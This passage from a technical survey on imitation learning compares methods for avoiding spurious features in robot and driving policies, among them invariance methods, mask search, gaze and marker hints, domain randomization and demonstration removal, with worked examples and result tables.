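The router clearly finds useful parts of the image. In most of the sampled frames, its weight falls on the object being moved and its destination, though it sometimes spreads to the arm and the wall. But random tokens are a weak comparison, because many show empty background, so any method that finds the objects would beat them. The drop of 11 points also shows that the full policy uses information outside the selected tokens. One could test for spurious features by changing the tablecloth and checking whether the robot's actions change.

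### Did the environment change between training and use?

None of the robot tests introduced a deliberate change of this kind, though the kitchen tests come closest. RoboCasa365 has 2,500 kitchens for pretraining and 10 target kitchens, and the two groups share no fixtures, appliances or textures. The benchmark supplies demonstrations for both groups. Cheng and colleagues tested in the target kitchens but don't specify which kitchens their training demonstrations came from. The policy faced a real change of domain only if the training data excluded the target kitchens, and even then the change doesn't isolate any particular spurious feature.

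LIBERO's standard evaluation has no shift, and *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) shows that its scores can be misleading. Policies that succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks mostly fail when objects start in different positions. On one group of tasks, the best policy succeeded 38% of the time after such a change, and two others never did. The Franka test has no reported change of scene either, even though a changed tablecloth is the paper's opening example. The synthetic test used a hidden setting with up to five values to vary how the nuisance variables behaved, but their behavior also varied in the training data.

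The experiments therefore support using the router to improve a robot policy, but they provide almost no evidence on whether it keeps the policy working well when the environment changes, which is the main reason to select causes.

### Starting from objects or points

A more practical approach is to have another model separate the scene into parts, then use the demonstrations to choose among them. *Deep Object-Centric Representations for Generalizable Robot Learning* (Devin, Abbeel and colleagues, 2017) used attention to find which objects predict the demonstrated movements, and refined the choice by adding distractors to the demonstrations.

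The strongest recent results under shift come from Zhang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *ATK*. They scatter candidate points over one image of the scene, and a pretrained tracker follows each point through all the recordings. A mask then learns which points to keep, using the cloning loss plus a penalty on the number of points. They trained a real robot on four kitchen tasks with 30 to 80 demonstrations each, then tested it 20 times per task and condition. The average success rates below add one change after another, from left to right:

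| Policy's input | New object positions | New background | Added distractors | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 42.5% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |
| All candidate points | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Points chosen by GPT-4 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Points chosen by the mask | 81.3% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 55.0% |

The policy with all the points barely worked even before the background changed, so we can't use it to measure how much harm spurious points do after the change. GPT-4 is a better comparison because it picked the same number of points. But the policy using its choices failed completely on two of the four tasks, so the demonstrations evidently contained useful information about which points matter.

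Near-copies are less of a problem here than in a driving log. Ten points on the same pan move almost identically, and the mask may keep any of them, but all of them stay on the pan in every kitchen. The method is still sensitive to tuning and to the camera's viewpoint, though the robot coped with three new viewpoints when it could correct for the camera's known position. *On the Generalization Capabilities, Design Choices and Limitations of Keypoint Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that current image models also limit keypoint policies when objects turn by large angles.

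*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) applies a mask to a mixture of separated and entangled features. The policy receives the robot's own state, a bounding box for each object and the activations of an image network. The mask is a fixed matrix $M$ that turns the features $s$ into $z = Ms$. Each row's weights sum to one, so giving one feature more weight leaves less for the others. The mask is trained with the ordinary cloning loss, which doesn't guarantee that it selects the right features, because the policy network can undo any invertible mixing in $M$. In simulation, however, the mask learned to keep the robot's state and the target's bounding box while suppressing the distractors.

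Parekh and colleagues then changed the table, the lighting and the look of the blocks. Success fell by at least 45% for every policy, though theirs still did significantly better than most of the others. They suspect that some entangled activations had kept small weights and shifted sharply with the new images. Their policy again beat ordinary cloning in a test on a real robot arm with a white sheet covering the table. The size of the advantage is unclear, since the paper gives it as at least 30% in one place and about 9% in another. Parekh and colleagues also warn that in small datasets, irrelevant features can correlate with the actions by chance and get through the mask.

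Slots separate objects without labels. Each slot is a list of numbers, and slots compete for patches of the image so that each patch goes mainly to one slot. The policy usually receives every slot, so this method doesn't select which objects the policy uses. In a simulated task where a robot moved a cube to a target, Li and colleagues got 55.0% success with slots and 32.6% with a single summary of the image from the same underlying network. The cube and target were in new positions, but the scene was otherwise unchanged.

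*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) tested slots in changed scenes. On a real arm facing new distractors and textures, slots raised average success from 7% to 28%, and to 41% after extra training on robot videos. In simulation, they helped with new textures and lighting, but with added distractors success fell from 39% to 21%. Some distractors had ended up in the same slot as the target object, so the objects were entangled again. Increasing the number of slots from 10 to 20 made the video-trained version more robust to distractors but lowered its success in the familiar scene from 76% to about 61%.

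A policy can also become insensitive to distractors and still lose information about the causes. Chavan and colleagues trained one policy on images with pasted-in distractors. When real distractors appeared in simulation, its internal state during placement barely changed, yet it put only 66% of the objects it had lifted into the right container. A second policy, whose state changed about ten times as much, put all the objects it had lifted into the right container. Its state contained clearer information about the container's position. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the second policy had also received a picture of the target.

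## How does the method compare with other routes to robustness?

DIGIC needs only recordings from one domain. Most alternatives need something more, such as recordings from a second city, a chance to run the policy, or hints from the demonstrator. Collecting this extra information takes time or money, but it can resolve questions that no independence test on the original recordings could.

### Recordings from several domains

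Invariance methods assume that the expert decides in the same way in every domain, while other relationships change between domains. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced the classic version, invariant causal prediction, in 2016. It tests every set of features to see whether the distribution of the action given those features is the same in all domains. It keeps only the features that belong to every set that passes.

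Suppose the light in a second city is red 70% of the time and the billboard there changes color at random. As before, the driver brakes at 96% of red lights and 4% of green ones:

| What is known | Braking in the first city | Braking in the second city | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0% | 68.4% | no |
| Billboard is red | 86.8% | 68.4% | no |
| Light is red | 96.0% | 96.0% | yes |
| Light and billboard are red | 96.0% | 96.0% | yes |

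Both sets that pass contain the light, and only one contains the billboard, so the method keeps the light and drops the billboard. This depends on the light being red at different rates in the two cities. If the light in the second city were also red half the time, the driver would brake on 50% of approaches in both. The empty set would then pass, and the method would return no features.

The number of sets doubles with each feature, so 50 features give about a quadrillion. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids the search by training a single policy with a penalty. In a simple form, it minimizes

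$$\sum_{e}\left[R_e(\pi) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,\pi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $R_e$ is the prediction error in domain $e$, $w\,\pi$ is the policy's output multiplied by $w$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if rescaling the output would not reduce the error in any domain.

Suppose a driver steers in proportion to the car's distance from the middle of the lane, with a weight of 2, and a display shows that distance in one city and double that distance in another. A policy that uses the display needs a weight of 2 in the first city and 1 in the second. Fitting both cities together gives a weight of 1.2, which steers too weakly in the first city and too hard in the second, so the penalty is positive. A policy that uses the true distance needs a weight of 2 in both cities, so its penalty is zero.

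### Exact copies need a second domain

With recordings from only one city, the display is an exact copy of the distance, and nothing in the data can separate them. The second city solves this problem. If the policy puts weight $w_3$ on the distance and $w_2$ on the display, fitting both cities requires

$$w_3 + w_2 = 2, \qquad w_3 + 2w_2 = 2,$$

so $w_2 = 0$ and $w_3 = 2$. Plain cloning on the combined recordings would also find these weights, given enough data, because no other linear policy fits.

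Independence tests on the combined recordings would also work, as long as they leave out the number that identifies the city. The display reading and the city together determine the distance exactly, so a flexible test that held both fixed would discard the distance as redundant, even though it is the true cause.

A second copy may require a third city. Suppose another display shows the distance multiplied by 1 in the first city and by 3 in the second. Then a weight of 3 on the distance, −2 on the old display and 1 on the new display fits both cities perfectly, as do infinitely many other sets of weights.

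### An invariant representation for imitation

Bica and colleagues developed Invariant Causal Imitation Learning (ICIL) for fixed demonstrations from at least two domains. It splits each observation into a shared part, which the policy receives, and a domain-specific part. One training term makes it hard for a classifier to identify a demonstration's domain from the shared part. Other terms require the two parts to carry no information about each other but to predict the next observation together. The policy learns to match the expert's actions from the shared part. To limit drift, training also penalizes actions that would probably lead to observations unlike those in the demonstrations.

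The classifier term requires more than a stable decision rule. If the light is red 50% of the time in one city and 70% in the other, a classifier can correctly identify the city from the light's color alone on 60% of approaches. The term therefore discourages the policy from using the light, even though the light is the true cause. Bica and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the causes have the same distribution in every domain. Invariant causal prediction needed this difference to identify the light in the earlier example.

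In three of their four simulated tasks, Bica and colleagues used the copied variables later reused in DIGIC's tests. In the fourth, an Atari game, they rotated the screen 10 degrees left in one training domain and 10 degrees right in the other, then tested with no rotation. ICIL consistently earned higher rewards than the other methods in the new domains. Adding the IRM penalty to four existing imitation methods generally did not help, and it made training less stable.

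They also used real hospital records to predict when clinicians would put a patient on a ventilator. The spurious feature was artificial and equaled the clinician's action 10% of the time in one training domain, 20% in the other and 80% in the test. If the feature is a yes-or-no flag, a policy that always does the opposite of the flag matches the clinician 85% of the time in training and 20% in the test.

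| Method | Accuracy in the new domain | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 78.3% | 0.762 |
| Behavior cloning with IRM | 79.1% | 0.767 |
| Best other method (ValueDICE) | 79.4% | 0.784 |
| ICIL | 85.5% | 0.856 |

This experiment is useful because independence tests within one domain would probably fail on it. Bica and colleagues calculated the flag from the action, so it behaves like a recorded effect of the action and stays informative about the action even when the patient's condition is known. A correct independence test would therefore keep the flag as an input. Comparing domains reveals the problem because the link between the flag and the action changes. However, the experiment measures agreement with clinicians, not whether patients would have done better.

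### When the spurious feature behaves the same everywhere

More domains don't help if the spurious feature behaves the same way in all of them. Chen and colleagues show this with a three-feature example. In the junction case, the features would be the light, the billboard and a code for the city. The code has one value throughout the first city and another throughout the second. Everything else has the same distribution in both cities, and the billboard is linked to the light in the same way.

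The driver therefore brakes on 86.8% of approaches with a red billboard in each city, so comparing the cities gives no reason to reject the billboard. Chen and colleagues say that cross-domain methods would wrongly identify it as a cause. That is true of a method that keeps every stable feature. Invariant causal prediction would avoid the mistake, but it would leave the policy with no inputs, because the empty set also passes here. IRM would behave like ordinary cloning, because its penalty cannot distinguish a policy that uses only the light from one that also uses the billboard.

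An independence test within either city removes the billboard, so the two approaches complement each other.

Chen and colleagues tested IRM combined with DIGIC's mask on two control tasks. They trained on several domains and added a spurious feature that behaved the same way in all of them. Over ten repetitions, IRM alone transferred about as well as cloning, and IRM with the mask did best. This agrees with the theory, but the result is hard to interpret without a random-mask control, which the single-domain tests also lacked. IRM is also a weak starting point, since it gave little benefit in Bica and colleagues' tests and did worse than a plain neural network in Reddy and colleagues' comparison.

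### Trying out policies or asking the expert

De Haan and colleagues ruled out the PC algorithm for their own tasks because faithfulness failed there. Instead, they choose among feature masks by interacting with the environment or the expert. They first train one network on randomly drawn masks, giving it the mask as an extra input so that it learns a different policy for each one. With 50 features there are too many masks to try, so the search scores each feature separately. It runs the policy with a few masks, fits a linear regression of the total reward on the features that were switched on, and draws the next masks mostly from the features with high scores.

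In MountainCar and Hopper, this search found exactly the true causes after tens of trial runs. In Hopper, a competing method, which trains a policy through trial runs until it behaves like the expert, needed about 1,500 runs to do as well. For the three Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each screen to 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong and UpNDown, the search then produced a policy that did as well as one that had never received the previous action. In Enduro, the search improved the policy.

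The search can also use expert queries instead of rewards. It collects situations in which the masks lead to different actions, queries the expert on what to do, and favors the masks whose actions match the expert's. This identified the correct causes in MountainCar and Hopper with far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that queries the expert about situations the learner has reached. It did not work on the Atari games, and De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

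Trial runs show that the policy shouldn't rely on the brake indicator, but they don't show the same about a billboard that keeps matching the light, or about the rescaled copies in DIGIC's tests. The policy does fairly well if the mask includes either the light or the billboard, so the regression gives both a positive score and the search may keep both.

Setting the starting conditions can be enough to choose a mask for some systems. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) do this in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, without rewards, further expert queries or a known causal graph. At the junction, this would mean starting some recordings with a red light and a green billboard. Under their assumptions, the algorithm never removes a true cause, though it may keep some spurious features. They applied it to two simple control systems, balancing a pole on a cart and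 reaching with a robot arm.

### The two-armed robot

Chen, Zhang and colleagues used this search to choose the mask for their two-armed robot, which then passed the cube on in 82% of attempts without the distractors. They call the method Causal-ACT.

The search improved the policy, but it probably did not identify the causes. The mask covers 153,600 activations of an image network, and a linear regression on only 50 trials cannot determine a separate score for each activation. It can still find a mask that earns more reward than a random one.

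The location of the trials also matters, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues do not specify it. In the training scene, the unmodified policy already handed over the cube 89% of the time, so removing the distractors from its inputs could increase the reward only slightly. If the trials took place in a scene without the distractors, the search used the test environment, and the comparison with the unmodified policy was not quite fair.

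They argue that the features need not be disentangled. Their proof shows that the expert's rule is well defined even if the features influence one another, but not that a mask can separate the target from the background when one activation responds to both. De Haan and colleagues tested such mixing by rotating the inputs in MountainCar. After 30 trial runs, the average reward was −145 with mixed inputs and −137 with separate ones. After 20 questions to the expert, it was −165 with mixed inputs and −140 with separate ones.

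### Is the problem causal at all?

Spencer and colleagues argue that causal confusion is a form of covariate shift, where the inputs change between training and use but the right action for each input stays the same. On this view, the learner needs to give more weight to the recorded situations it will encounter when it is in control, and doesn't need to identify what caused what.

In the recording of 1,000 frames, the driver brakes exactly when the light is red, in ten spells. Only 10 frames show a red light with a dark brake indicator. A policy that copies the indicator never brakes, so if the lights keep their schedule, this situation occurs in 500 of every 1,000 frames when the policy drives. Each of the 10 recorded frames should therefore count 50 times. With these weights, copying the indicator is wrong half the time instead of 2% of the time, and following the light is still always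 right.

Spencer and colleagues propose the ALICE family of methods, which estimate such weights or make similar corrections by running the learner in a simulator. If no situation is more than $C$ times as common for the learner as for the expert, plain cloning with an error rate of $\epsilon$ can make up to about $TC\epsilon$ errors over $T$ decisions. Correcting for the shift reduces this to about $T\epsilon$. In the example, $C$ is 50 and $\epsilon$ is 0.02, so the bound for plain cloning is about one error per frame.

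Reweighting the recordings cannot make up for a situation that never occurs in them. Spencer and colleagues conclude that in that case the learner needs further access to the expert, unless it can represent the expert's rule exactly and has enough data to learn it. They also accept that a hidden cause can make a policy fail even with unlimited data.

When all the causes are recorded, the two explanations describe the same failure. The brake indicator does not cause the expert's action, and its relationship with the right action also changes when the learner takes over. Their remedies differ in practice. Reweighting keeps every input but needs a simulator of the environment where the policy will work. Causal selection removes inputs and, if it succeeds, also protects the policy in cities that nobody has simulated.

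### Hints from the person giving the demonstrations

The expert usually knows something about why they acted, and even a small hint about this can help. Wen and colleagues assume that the misleading information is the previous action, so they can train the policy to ignore it using recordings alone, without the trial runs that de Haan and colleagues need.

A camera can record where people look while they demonstrate. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) add a term to the training loss that encourages the network to concentrate on the parts of the image where the demonstrators looked. GABRIL's improvement over cloning was about 179% larger than that of other methods in Atari games and 76% larger in the CARLA driving simulator, or about 2.8 and 1.8 times as large.

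Gaze data would help with the brake indicator, which drivers rarely look at while braking. It would be less useful at the junction, because the billboard is directly behind the light and the driver's eyes point at both. Gaze must also be recorded during the demonstrations, so this method can't be used on a dataset collected without it.

In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a human teacher sticks small printed markers on important objects and describes the task aloud, for example "pick up the cup." The software finds the marked and mentioned objects in each image and blacks out everything else. A network learns to act from these images, and part of its internal representation is trained to predict the marker positions. A second network then learns to produce the same representation from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or speech when it works alone. The software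 also paints over the markers in the training images.

Hints can show a robot which rule to follow when several fit the demonstrations equally well. If a bowl always stands in the same place relative to a cup, for example, reaching for the cup and reaching for a spot beside the bowl both fit every recording. Dai and colleagues built such coincidences into four tasks on a real robot arm. In one, a tomato can was always present when the teacher stirred vegetables, and a sauce bottle when the teacher scooped meat. With 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, CIVIL, which uses such hints, did better than two other methods on all four tasks when the coincidences no longer held.

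The simulated results are harder to attribute to spurious features. In one task, the robot had to pick up a red block that never appeared in the middle of the table during the demonstrations. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded with the block in the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL had also received extra images of random scenes across the table, with the block's position labeled. These labels filled a gap in coverage rather than removing a misleading input.

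For the linear policies that Dai and colleagues analyze, the average squared prediction error is proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of demonstrations. Ten times as many inputs therefore require about ten times as many demonstrations for the same error, which is a good reason to remove irrelevant inputs. Dai and colleagues also claim that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but this does not follow from their assumptions.

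The hints took little time. In a study with ten users, each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about 11 demonstrations without hints and 9 with them. Dai and colleagues then trained one policy on seven minutes of data with hints and another on seven minutes without, and the policy trained with hints did significantly better. Eight of the users had worked with robots before, so beginners might find it harder.

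Blacking out the background can't remove a spurious feature that is part of a marked object or inside it. In one of the real tasks, the robot had to pull a bowl that always contained a plastic eggplant during training, so any box drawn around the bowl also contained the eggplant. Marking objects also depends on the teacher knowing what they responded to, and they may not know this for a skill that has become automatic.

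### Changing the demonstrations

One can also break the misleading correlation in the data and leave the policy's inputs alone. Domain randomization does this by varying the scene while the expert demonstrates. Chen, Zhang and colleagues recorded new demonstrations with one to six distracting cubes in varying colors and positions, then tested the robot with none:

| Training scenes | Scenes with only one or two distractors | Success without distractors |
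|---|---|---|
| Six distractors in fixed positions | 0% | 23% |
| Six distractors, varied | 0% | 34% |
| Usually five or six, varied | 0.1% | 48% |
| Often four to six, varied | 2% | 61% |
| One to six equally often, varied | 33% | 91% |

The best version beat Causal-ACT's 82% without searching for causes, but its success depended heavily on training scenes that resembled the test scenes. Someone has to guess which features will change, and collecting the extra demonstrations is much more expensive with a real robot than in simulation.

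Editing recorded images costs less than recording new demonstrations, but it is riskier. Changing the colors in an image while keeping the recorded action is correct only if the expert would have ignored the change. Dai and colleagues point out that this confuses a robot that must choose objects by color. At the junction, recoloring would teach the policy to ignore the light.

Deleting demonstrations can also remove a correlation. Of the 1,000 original approaches, 450 have a red light with a red billboard, 450 have both green, and each of the two mismatches occurs 50 times. Keeping 50 of each combination makes the billboard useless for predicting what the driver does, but it throws away 800 approaches. If the billboard had always matched the light, deletion could not help, because there would be no mismatches to keep.

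Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, choose which demonstrations to remove without first naming a spurious feature. They run the trained policy, label each run a success or a failure, and estimate the effect of each demonstration $\xi$ by

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is a trial run of $H$ steps, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The term $\psi$ estimates how much the log-probability of action $a'$ in situation $s'$ would rise if the recorded step $(s,a)$ had more weight in training. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed runs more likely, and the method removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations.

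In one test, a real robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but each usually occurred with its own background color. Every test run used the white background that had usually accompanied horizontal pulling. The original policy succeeded in 11 of 25 runs (44%), often failing because it pulled horizontally and the book on top fell. After CUPID removed demonstrations of horizontal pulling with a white background, the policy succeeded in 21 of 25 runs (84%), an improvement unlikely to be due to chance.

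In another test, a robot had to move a recycling bin under a shelf, and two-thirds of the demonstrations showed it sliding the bin. Agia and colleagues then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always failed, while the policies trained on the demonstrations CUPID selected succeeded 84% to 88% of the time by picking up the bin more often. Causal selection could not have achieved this by masking inputs, because the change was not visible in the camera images. The policies improved by imitating only some of the expert's demonstrations, so they no longer matched the expert in the sense of Theorem 1.

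CUPID used 25 labeled runs per task on the real robot, so someone who has only recordings can't use it. The runs also have to reveal the problem. If the background color had still matched the correct movement during those runs, they would have provided much less evidence for removing the misleading demonstrations.

### What each route needs

The table assumes that each method has enough data and works as intended.

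| Route | Extra information needed | What it can detect or correct | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence tests in one domain | None | Features that add nothing once the causes are known, even if they behave the same everywhere | Exact copies, recorded effects of the action, hidden causes |
| Comparing domains | Recordings from at least two domains that differ in the right way | Features whose link with the action changes, including exact copies | Features that behave the same in all training domains |
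| Choosing a mask by trial runs | Rewards from running the policy | Features that mislead the policy once it is in control | Features that stay reliable during the trials |
| Choosing a mask by asking the expert | An expert who can answer new questions | Features that make candidate policies disagree with the expert | Tasks where agreement is a poor guide to success |
| Reweighting the recordings | A simulator of the environment where the policy will work | Situations that are rare in the recordings but common in use | Situations the expert never met, hidden causes |
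| Gaze, markers and speech | Hints recorded with the demonstrations | Objects the expert ignored, even if they always accompany the target | Spurious features on or behind the target, causes the expert can't report |
| Varied scenes | New demonstrations in changed scenes | Correlations with any feature that someone varies | Features nobody thought to vary |
| Removing demonstrations | Trial runs labeled as successes or failures | Demonstrations that lead the policy to fail | Correlations with no exceptions in the recordings |
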